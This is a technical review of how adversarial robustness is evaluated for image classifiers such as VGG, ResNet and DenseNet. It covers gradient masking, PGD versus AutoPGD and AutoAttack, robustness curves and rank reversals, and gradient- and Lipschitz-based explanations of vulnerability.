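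High confidence would fit the difference between the datasets, since PGD accuracy was 20% or more on CIFAR-10 but at most 7.4% on CIFAR-100, where a network choosing among 100 classes is less often nearly certain. However, high confidence doesn't always stop PGD. MadryLab's ResNet-50 fell to 0.00%, and that library attacks the cross-entropy by default. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether confidence or a scaling error was to blame. A scaling error would shrink the budget equally for all five networks, so VGG-16 would still be the weakest, at a budget of about 2/255, but saturated probabilities from high confidence could have changed the ranking.

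### Gradient masking

Overconfidence is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three reasons a defence's gradients can mislead an attack. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the network's behaviour on the next. The rest pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For the first kind, the attacker can run the network unchanged but replace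 the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Gradient masking can be detected. Without it, an iterative attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack with access to the weights should beat one without. Accuracy should also reach zero once the perturbation budget is large enough to erase the image. If random guessing within the budget finds errors that PGD missed, the gradients caused PGD to miss them.

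Mądry and colleagues trained the narrow ResNet on FGSM images instead of PGD images. It then correctly classified 90.9% of FGSM-attacked images, more than the 87.4% for clean ones, but 0.0% of PGD-attacked images. It had learned to recognize the small set of changes that FGSM makes.

PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a robust MNIST network that seemed almost immune to PGD attacks that limit the overall length of the change, even at very large budgets. An attack that used only the network's predictions then found much smaller changes that worked. The first layer had learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold, which probably hid the gradient that PGD needs. The paper also found that PGD reaches similar losses from many random starts, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, since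 all the starts can fail for the same reason.

This means that high accuracy under PGD needs to be checked with a second attack that would fail for different reasons. It doesn't show that an ordinary VGG, ResNet or DenseNet masks its gradients by design.

### AutoPGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built such a set of attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their AutoPGD sets the step size automatically, starting at 2ε and checking progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. Each step also carries over some of the previous movement, which helps when the gradient keeps changing direction.

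A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero, so they also designed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₁ − z₃)

The numerator is the margin, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 40 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 40, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so larger logits alone don't protect a network.

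AutoAttack runs AutoPGD on the cross-entropy loss, then runs it again with a version of this ratio as the loss, targeting the most likely wrong classes one at a time. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot make it fail in the same way. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

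AutoPGD on its own gives less assurance. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that it lowered their CIFAR-10 scores by only one to two points, but this may not confirm their PGD results because the attack library they used runs AutoPGD on the cross-entropy by default. If they kept that setting, AutoPGD had the same weakness as PGD against confident networks, and a scaling error would have affected both.

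Croce and Hein then retested 49 published defences. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The gap between DenseNet-169 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is 6.2 points, so errors this large could easily create or hide it. But such errors may be rarer among ordinary networks, because researchers have usually adjusted a defence until it withstood their own attack, and nobody did that with a stock DenseNet.

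AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, lists a combination of two networks at 70.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but another attack reduced that to 69.71%.

### Why did the stronger attack do worse on ImageNet?

In Devaguptapu and colleagues' ImageNet results, all five networks kept more accuracy under AutoPGD than under PGD, which is odd because AutoPGD is meant to be the stronger attack. ResNet-18, for example, kept 2.41% top-5 accuracy under PGD and 21.65% under AutoPGD with ten restarts.

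A likely explanation is that AutoPGD works with top-1 accuracy. If it stopped as soon as the correct class lost first place, that class would usually be in second place, and top-5 accuracy would stay near 90%. The reported scores are far lower, so the attack must continue past the first error.

A slightly different explanation fits much better. AutoPGD's standard code skips images that the network already gets wrong. On ImageNet, "wrong" means that the network's top guess is wrong. But many of the skipped images have the correct class among the network's next four guesses, so they still count as correct in the top-5 score without ever being attacked.

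This can be checked by calculating the untouched share, which is clean top-5 accuracy minus clean top-1 accuracy. For ResNet-50 that is 92.86 − 76.13 = 16.73 points, using MadryLab's top-1 figure. If AutoPGD does about as well as PGD on all the other images, the total should be 16.73 + 4.68 = 21.41%, and the reported figure is 20.93%. The clean top-5 scores of all five networks match those published for the ready-made weights in the PyTorch software library, so PyTorch's top-1 scores can be used for the other four networks. The VGG-16 is the version with batch normalization.

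| Network | PGD, top-5 | Clean top-5 minus top-1 | Predicted AutoPGD | Reported AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 10.46% | 17.21 | 27.67% | 27.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.93% | 17.54 | 24.47% | 24.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 16.73 | 21.41% | 20.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.41% | 19.32 | 21.73% | 21.65% |
| VGG-16 | 1.55% | 18.16 | 19.71% | 19.57% |

The predictions are within about half a percentage point for every network and always slightly high, as expected if AutoPGD is a little stronger than PGD on the images it attacks. The one change in order, ResNet-18 beating ResNet-50 under AutoPGD, occurs only because more of ResNet-18's images were never attacked. After subtracting the untouched images, the accuracies under AutoPGD are 9.9%, 6.7%, 4.2%, 2.3% and 1.4%, in the same order as under PGD.

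The DenseNets' lead on ImageNet therefore holds up, and with 50,000 validation images it is far too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen. Its meaning is less clear, because it was measured in top-5 accuracy. MadryLab's PGD, with 20 or 100 steps, reduced what appear to be the same ResNet-50 weights to 0.01% top-1 accuracy. ResNet-50 therefore probably misclassified most of the 4.68% of images counted as correct under top-5, ranking the correct class second to fifth. The same may be true of DenseNet-169's 10.46%. If so, its advantage is that PGD pushes the correct class less far down the ranking, which is a real difference between the networks but would not stop an attacker from changing the top prediction.

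### When PGD aims at the wrong class

Jung and colleagues found a very large discrepancy in the expected direction. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks that search programs had picked for clean accuracy were 40% to 41% accurate under PGD and 18% to 19% accurate under AutoPGD.

AutoPGD searched for any change to the image that would cause a misclassification, while PGD, as Jung and colleagues define it, searched for one that would move the image into the class the network rated least likely. Suppose the correct class's score leads the runner-up's by 2 and the least likely class's by 12, and the budget allows the attack to reduce any one of these leads by 4. An attack targeting the runner-up succeeds, but one targeting the least likely class only cuts that lead to 8 and fails, unless it also happens to raise the runner-up's score above the correct class's.

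AutoPGD also took more steps than PGD, 100 compared with 40. In the library's default settings, each PGD step is a thirtieth of the perturbation budget. A pixel starting at its original value can therefore reach its limit only if no more than five of the 40 steps go in the wrong direction. Jung and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the steps.

PGD, the weaker attack, overstated the robustness of some networks more than others, which distorts comparisons between designs. The best AutoPGD score in the collection was 54.02%, and no network scored above 58.85% under PGD. The network with the best AutoPGD score therefore scored at most 4.8 points higher under PGD, while the networks picked for clean accuracy scored about 22 points higher. The networks picked for clean accuracy appear to be within 18 points of the best design under PGD, but they are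 35 points behind under AutoPGD.

Jung and colleagues also found that two attacks often rank the designs differently, and they suggest that different designs are susceptible to different attacks. That may be true for an attacker who has only one method, but a white-box attacker can try them all, so only the lowest score for each network matters. A high score under a weaker attack is weak evidence that the network is robust.

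These results also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255. AutoPGD brought accurate networks below 20% at an eighth of that budget, yet Devaguptapu and colleagues' five networks kept 19% to 24% accuracy under AutoPGD at the full budget.

### What a fair comparison needs

The same attack code should run on every network, with the budget in pixel units. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* argues more generally that, without a standard implementation, high accuracy may come from a robust model or from a weak attack. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues accidentally included a training penalty in the loss that they attacked, which weakened the attack and made their models look much more robust than they were.

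Researchers should then try to lower each score further. They can add steps until the accuracy stops falling, as MadryLab did when it went from 20 steps to 100, and repeat the attack with a margin-based loss. They can also count the gradient entries that are exactly zero, because PGD on the cross-entropy is not a fair test of two designs if one has many more zeros than the other. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack is a useful last check. If most designs end up near zero accuracy, researchers need to compare them using a smaller perturbation budget or the minimum distortion that causes an error.

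All networks must also be tested on the same images, chosen without regard to any of them. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, on two sets of photographs. On one set, the accuracy of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 fell to 0%. On the other, a set of hard-to-attack images, they kept 54.3%, 99.8% and 100%. But Pestana and colleagues had kept only photographs that ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 all labelled correctly, so the gap does not show that VGG-16 is much the weakest. The three networks used for filtering kept 87% to 100% on the hard set, while the four not used, including VGG-16, kept 41% to 58%.

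Comparisons must also control for training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that slightly different settings can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 points. That result is for adversarial training, but the difference is nearly as large as the gap between DenseNet-169 and VGG-16.

Each difference in accuracy between networks needs a confidence interval. Testing two networks on the same images makes that interval narrower, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If, out of 10,000 images, only the first network is right on 550 and only the second is right on 450, the first network's accuracy is 1.0 point higher. The standard error is about 0.3 points, roughly half what it would be if the two scores were treated as independent.

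That interval accounts only for the choice of images. To account for random variation in training, researchers have to train each design several times with different seeds. Khan and colleagues did something similar, with five training runs on different parts of the data, and the clean accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of about half a point. If the standard deviation of robust accuracy between seeds were one point, five runs of each design would give a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points on the difference between their averages. That would be just enough to confirm a lead of 1.9 points, such as DenseNet-169's on CIFAR-10.

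## Does the ranking change with the strength of the attack?

The ranking can change, sometimes completely. On CIFAR-10, after the single step of FGSM, DenseNet-169 had 54% accuracy and NSGA-Net, a network whose architecture was chosen by a search program, had 66%. After ten steps of PGD at the same budget, DenseNet-169 had 26% and NSGA-Net had 11%. VGG-16 was as accurate as ResNet-18 under FGSM but was the least accurate of the five hand-designed networks under PGD. A larger budget can also change the order, and so can limiting the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

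### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed such curves as a replacement for scores at a single budget, though it plots the error rate, which turns the curve upside down. The accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows. The drop between two budgets is the share of images whose minimum distortion lies between them.

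*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses binary search to find each image's minimum distortion, then uses those values to plot accuracy against perturbation size. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same method.

Two networks' accuracy curves can cross because the networks differ in the spread of their minimum distortions as well as the average. Suppose two networks both have 94% clean accuracy. Network A loses 23.5 percentage points for each pixel level added to the attack budget, until its accuracy reaches zero. Network B loses half of its remaining accuracy every two levels.

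| Budget | Network A | Network B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 94.0% | tie |
| 0.1/255 | 91.7% | 90.8% | A by 0.9 |
| 1/255 | 70.5% | 66.5% | A by 4.0 |
| 2/255 | 47.0% | 47.0% | tie |
| 3/255 | 23.5% | 33.2% | B by 9.7 |
| 4/255 | 0% | 23.5% | B by 23.5 |
| 8/255 | 0% | 5.9% | B by 5.9 |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0.4% | B by 0.4 |

A ranks above B in a test at 1/255 but below it at 4/255. At 0.1/255 the attack changes few answers, so any sizeable gap between the networks would have to come from a difference in their accuracy on clean images. At 16/255 both networks misclassify nearly every image.

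Every classifier's accuracy must eventually fall to zero as the attack budget grows, and Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curves until it does. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give an idea of the budget this takes. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found two from different classes that differ by no more than 27% of the range at any pixel. An attacker with a budget of half that difference, about 34/255, could turn both into the same picture, which no classifier can get right for both classes.

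The ranking also depends on which single number summarizes the curve. Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or the median distortion. If images misclassified before the attack count as zero, the median is 1.87 pixel levels for A and 1.82 for B, so A is slightly ahead. The mean, which equals the area under the curve, is 1.88 for A and 2.71 for B, so B is ahead.

### Do real curves cross?

Risse and colleagues proved that two classifiers can switch rank any finite number of times as the attack budget grows. For any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other is more accurate at every budget in the second. The proof places data points at chosen distances from the two decision boundaries, so it doesn't show how common these switches are in practice.

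They also found crossings among real networks. They took a small CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, which other researchers had trained in five ways, and attacked each version with PGD. These are the accuracies, converted from their error rates:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training plus a penalty for small margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
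| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty for several kinds of limit | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and fourth at 8/255. All five networks have the same design, so these changes in rank come from training and are not evidence that VGG and DenseNet would change places as the attack gets stronger. The last row still matters for comparing designs, because the ordinarily trained network had almost no accuracy left even at 4/255.

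Some changes in ranking don't matter in practice. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalizes the network when an attack changes its output. TRADES was more accurate under attack at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). At a budget of 0.15, an attacker can make some pictures from different classes identical.

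Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 30 hardened models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. With a limit on total change, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. With a per-pixel limit, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. However, the paper reports only one pair of models whose accuracy curves crossed beyond the usual per-pixel budget. One of the two, an ImageNet model, led the other by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but lost its lead at a larger budget.

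Most rank changes under the per-pixel limit therefore probably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still has a large influence, or among models that are nearly tied. Four of the ten ImageNet models scored between 51.3% and 54.1% at 4/255, on only 1,000 images, so their order could easily change. Scionis and colleagues recommend ranking models by the area under the curve, but acknowledge that this area does not show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones.

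### Limiting each pixel or the total change

Some attackers limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. PGD then steps along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, so the most sensitive pixels change the most. The two kinds of budget can't be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, while the usual Euclidean budget for these images is 0.5.

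Göpfert and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, switching between a per-pixel limit and a Euclidean limit only stretches or squeezes the robustness curve. The minimum distortion is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights under a per-pixel limit, or by the Euclidean length of the weights under a Euclidean limit. The amount of stretching depends on the classifier, so switching limits can still change how two classifiers rank.

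The classifier 3x₁ − 4x₂ from the earlier worked example and the classifier 6x₁ − 2.5 both have a score of 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0.25).

| Classifier | Minimum per-input distortion | Minimum Euclidean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 4x₂ | 0.5/7 = 0.071 | 0.5/5 = 0.100 |
| 6x₁ − 2.5 | 0.5/6 = 0.083 | 0.5/6 = 0.083 |

The first classifier is easier to fool under a per-input limit but harder to fool under a Euclidean one. It uses both inputs, and a per-input limit lets the attacker change both by the full amount.

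When a decision boundary is curved, even the shape of the graph of accuracy against attack budget can depend on how perturbation size is measured. Göpfert and colleagues constructed points all at a Euclidean distance of 1 from a parabolic boundary. Under a Euclidean limit, the classifier fails on all of them at the same budget, while under a per-pixel limit it fails on more of them as the budget grows.

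Two ResNet-18 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 show the same reversal. Under per-pixel attacks with a budget of 8/255, the network trained against per-pixel attacks kept 57.4% accuracy, and the one trained against Euclidean attacks kept 44.0%. Under Euclidean attacks with a budget of 0.5, the first network kept 65.3% and the second kept 77.1%.

### The reversal between FGSM and PGD

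Devaguptapu and colleagues compared their five hand-designed CIFAR-10 networks with five whose architectures were chosen by search programs. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255. One was a version of FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget.

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 53.53% | 49.47% | 26.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.43% | 48.33% | 24.27% |
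| VGG-16 | 52.42% | 46.16% | 20.03% |
| NSGA-Net (searched) | 66.08% | 56.16% | 11.10% |
| DARTS (searched) | 58.53% | 45.03% | 7.09% |
| ProxylessNAS (searched) | 51.73% | 58.38% | 3.22% |

Four of the five searched networks beat every hand-designed one under FGSM, but all five lost to every hand-designed one under PGD. Just adding a random start to FGSM dropped DARTS below all the hand-designed networks. VGG-16 was ahead of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 under ordinary FGSM, and its deficit only became clear under PGD.

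The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-100, where NSGA-Net beat DenseNet-169 under FGSM (34.9% vs. 22.7%) but lost to it under PGD (2.3% vs. 7.4%). On ImageNet, the reversal was only partial. DenseNet-169 led under both attacks, but all six searched networks beat ResNet-50 under FGSM and only two did under PGD.

NSGA-Net lost another 55 points of accuracy when PGD replaced FGSM, compared with 27 for DenseNet-169. A likely cause is that the loss of searched networks such as NSGA-Net curves more sharply around each image, so FGSM's single step more often ends at an image the network still classifies correctly. Gradient masking would produce a similar pattern. Devaguptapu and colleagues did not measure curvature, but a simple check would be whether accuracy falls when the FGSM step is shortened.

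The researchers tested whether the weakness came from the building blocks available to the search program or from the search itself. Four randomly assembled networks that used DARTS's building blocks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, while three searched networks made from similar blocks kept only 7% to 10%. This suggests that the search, which selects for clean accuracy, is responsible, but the random networks varied too much for the evidence to be strong.

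A white-box attacker can choose whichever attack lowers accuracy most, so only a model's lowest score counts. NSGA-Net scores 66% under FGSM but 9.8% under AutoPGD, so its robust accuracy is at most 9.8%. The reversal therefore does not mean that NSGA-Net is robust to one kind of attack and DenseNet-169 to another.

Dong and colleagues found a similar effect with two hardened models on CIFAR-10. Their appendix describes one, ADP, as a combination of three ResNet-110 networks trained to make different mistakes, and the other as an adversarially trained wide ResNet. Both kept 56.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Under an iterative version of FGSM, ADP kept 12.2% and the wide ResNet 48.3%. The median distortion needed to fool ADP fell from 0.037 to 0.008 of the pixel range, so the FGSM figure was more than four times too high.

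### Rank correlations across 6,466 designs

Jung and colleagues examined this question on a much larger scale, with thousands of designs trained in the same way. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of design pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and rankings that agree on half the pairs score 0.

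On CIFAR-10, rankings were generally more similar between two budgets for the same attack than between two different attacks. This suggests the choice of attack matters more than a moderate change of budget. Part of the disagreement between PGD and AutoPGD may come from the version of PGD used, which targeted the least likely class.

Choosing a design by its FGSM accuracy can select one that does poorly under AutoPGD. In the paper's search experiment, a program looking for designs with high FGSM accuracy at 1/255 found networks that averaged 69.10%, close to the collection's maximum of 69.24%. Under AutoPGD at the same budget, those networks averaged 23.18%, about 31 points below the collection's best design, which kept 54.02%.

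Jung and colleagues also compared rankings between datasets. FGSM rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet were positively correlated, but for the other attacks the correlations were close to zero or even negative. Noise may explain some of this, because at large budgets most designs have little accuracy left and a few images can change the order. But noise alone would not explain consistently negative correlations.

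### More steps, more restarts and the step of failure

Adding steps and restarts to an attack does not necessarily change the ranking. In Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, all ten networks, some found by architecture search and others designed by hand, ranked in the same order under AutoPGD with ten restarts as under ten-step PGD. However, both attacks may share the same fault.

Extra PGD steps can remove much more accuracy from some networks than from others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares PGD with 10 and 200 steps, using five restarts for each, on 42 image encoders. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict how much more accuracy a network would lose by step 200 (rank correlation −0.006), but a measure of how far the margin had dropped in the first 10 steps predicted it well (correlation 0.811). High accuracy at 10 steps therefore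 doesn't rule out a large later loss. The accuracy rankings at 10 and 200 steps may still be similar, because the near-zero correlation is with the later loss, not with accuracy at 200 steps.

Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of steps at a fixed budget. They regard a network that takes 100 steps to break as more resistant than one that takes 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. That makes sense if computing time limits the attacker, but needing 90 more steps does not improve the network's worst-case accuracy.

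Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happens at each step. He trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 grayscale pictures of clothes. One version had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 0.1 | PGD accuracy at 0.2 |
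|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two hardened networks were 2.3 points apart at a budget of 0.1 and almost 60 points apart at 0.2.

For each network, Durgule then tracked a 20-step attack at a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly. He recorded the loss, the similarity between successive gradients and the first step at which the network gave a wrong answer. The two hardened networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but the more robust of the two had less steady gradients. Its average similarity at the first step was 0.20, compared with 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1.

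The three networks differed most in the step at which they failed. The standard network usually failed at the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps throughout the attack, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

The comparison slightly understates the loss's value as a measure, because Durgule recorded the paths at a budget of 0.1 but judged them partly by accuracy at 0.2. At 0.1 the two hardened networks had similar accuracies, so we would expect similar losses. About 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived at that budget, which also limits how much their failure steps can differ. The step of failure also depends on the step size, so it is comparable only between networks that face the same attack settings. Durgule tested one small architecture on one dataset, so his results don't show whether the step of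 failure would also distinguish VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

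## Why does the same perturbation move some networks further?

Networks differ in how strongly their logits respond to each pixel, so the same perturbation can shift one network's logits much more than another's. The shift changes the prediction only if it eliminates the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the next-highest logit. To a first approximation, the minimum distortion needed to misclassify an image is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient with respect to the input pixels. This approximation is accurate for very small perturbations but much less accurate at 8/255, the budget used in most comparisons between VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

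### Margin divided by gradient

Let m(x) be the margin on image x and δ the change to the pixel values. For a small change,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σ δᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over all pixel values. No δᵢ may exceed ε in either direction. The attacker lowers the margin most by moving every pixel value the full distance ε against the sign of its gradient, much as FGSM does. The margin then falls to about

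m(x) − ε · G, with G = Σ |∂m/∂xᵢ|

and the answer changes once ε exceeds m/G.

Suppose that networks A and B both have a margin of 2 on some image, but G is 40 for A and 100 for B. An attack with a budget of 8/255, or 0.0314 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, lowers A's margin by 1.25 and B's by 3.14, so only B's prediction changes. The last two rows of the table show two different changes to B, each of which raises its margin to 6.

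| Network | Margin | G | Margin after an attack at 8/255 | Minimum distortion (m/G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.050 (12.8/255) |
| B | 2 | 100 | −1.14 | 0.020 (5.1/255) |
| B with a larger margin, same gradient | 6 | 100 | 2.86 | 0.060 (15.3/255) |
| B with every logit tripled | 6 | 300 | −3.41 | 0.020 (5.1/255) |

Suppose network A has a margin of 2 and network B has a margin of 6. If their gradients are the same, B is harder to fool. But if B's margin is larger only because its logits are three times A's, its gradient is also three times as large, and B is exactly as easy to fool as A. Comparing how easily networks can be fooled therefore requires both the margin and the gradient.

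With more than two classes, the attacker can target the wrong class with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient sum, which isn't always the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a gradient sum of 40, reaching it takes a budget of 0.05. A third class that trails by 3 with a gradient sum of 100 takes only 0.03.

The gradient sum also explains why random noise of the same size changes the margin so little. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR image had equal magnitude, the effects of random ±ε changes would mostly cancel, and their typical total would be about 55 (√3072) times smaller than the attack's. Noise at 8/255 would then move B's margin by about 0.06 instead of 3.14.

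Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the link between gradients and vulnerability in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained many copies of one convolutional design on CIFAR-10, using several methods that discourage large gradients, each at several strengths. They attacked the copies using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. Vulnerability rose with the average size of the loss gradient, along nearly the same curve for every training method. This is good evidence that gradients explain most of the vulnerability at small budgets. But because all the copies had the same design, the experiment can't show whether gradients explain the gap between DenseNet and VGG. The loss gradient is also an imperfect substitute for m/G because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, rescaling the weights changes the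 loss without changing any answers.

### Lipschitz constants

The ratio m/G uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may grow as the attack moves away from that image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtained a guarantee by using the largest gradient anywhere within a chosen distance of the image. Suppose the margin over every wrong class is at least 2 and no gradient sum exceeds 50 within 0.04 of the image. Any perturbation smaller than 0.04 lowers each margin by less than 0.04 × 50 = 2, so it can't change the answer. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the guarantee equals the true minimum distortion.

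The largest nearby gradient is hard to find in a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out a bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A simpler approach uses one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L times the size of the input change. Suppose L bounds the change in each logit under an attack that changes each pixel by at most ε. The correct logit can then fall by at most Lε while a rival rises by at most Lε, so the prediction cannot change if ε is below m/(2L), where m is the correct logit's original lead over its nearest rival. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives this guarantee.

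This guarantee is often far too conservative, because L has to bound the slope at the steepest point in the whole input space, even if that point is far from any real image. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local bounds on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

Computing L exactly is also impractical for large networks, so researchers usually settle for an upper bound. The most common one multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A convolutional layer's constant, with Euclidean distances, is the most it can stretch any input. ReLU, the usual operation between layers, sets negative values to zero and has a constant of 1. (Batch normalization contributes a factor too.)

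*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that the product overestimates L because each layer's constant comes from the one direction that layer stretches most, and these directions may not line up. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product bound doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, since the same bound would hold for any operation with a constant of 1.

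These errors multiply with depth. If the bound were twice too high at every layer, the product would be about 65,000 times too high after 16 layers and 10³⁶ times too high after 120. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found a similar gap for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gradient they measured on a sample of 200,000 images.

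The largest measured gradient is a lower bound on L, and it seems to be much closer to L than the product bound is. In a problem with only two input variables, Khromov and Singh could search almost the entire input space. This dense search gave 144, while the lower bound was 136 and the product bound was 389.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a ResNet block with a skip connection, which outputs F(x) + x. The block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of F. This bound can overstate the block's sensitivity because it assumes that F(x) and x always change in the same direction. If F(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves every change. The extra 1 therefore doesn't show that ResNets are more sensitive than plain networks. For networks with many routes from input to output, the review multiplies the Lipschitz constants along each route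 and adds up the products. According to the review, the total can be quite loose because the number of routes grows so fast.

In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of sensitivity based on how strongly a network's output probabilities can respond to a small change in the image. They derive formulas that bound this sensitivity for VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and transformer networks, and rank the designs by these bounds. They report a strong correlation between the measure and vulnerability on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images. This correlation supports the measure more than the theoretical ranking, because a design with a higher bound can still have a lower actual sensitivity.

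A measure based on probabilities also depends on confidence. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class. If a network has a margin of 2, tripling its logits lowers the measure by almost 80% but doesn't make the network any harder to fool.

### Image size and wiring before training

Goodfellow and colleagues estimate an attacker's influence as εmn, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of pixel values. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image, so the attacker would have 49 times as much influence if m stayed the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m shrinks as n grows, because programmers usually set the initial weights at random with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals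 from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. The sizes of n such weights add up to a total that grows like n/√n = √n, so the attacker's influence is 7 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR.

They proved that the same rule holds for deep networks at initialization, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. The gradient for one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights unless a ReLU blocks it. The weights into a unit with k inputs have a mean square of 2/k, and ReLU blocks about half of all signals. Each unit on a path therefore multiplies the path's mean squared contribution by 1/k.

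In a network with d pixel values and one hidden layer of h units, each path from a pixel to the output adds 1/(dh) on average to that pixel's squared gradient. Each pixel has h such paths, so the total is 1/d, whatever the width h. The same holds in deeper networks, because a wider layer adds paths but weakens each one in proportion. Each pixel's gradient is therefore about 1/√d in size, and the sum of these sizes over all d pixels grows like √d.

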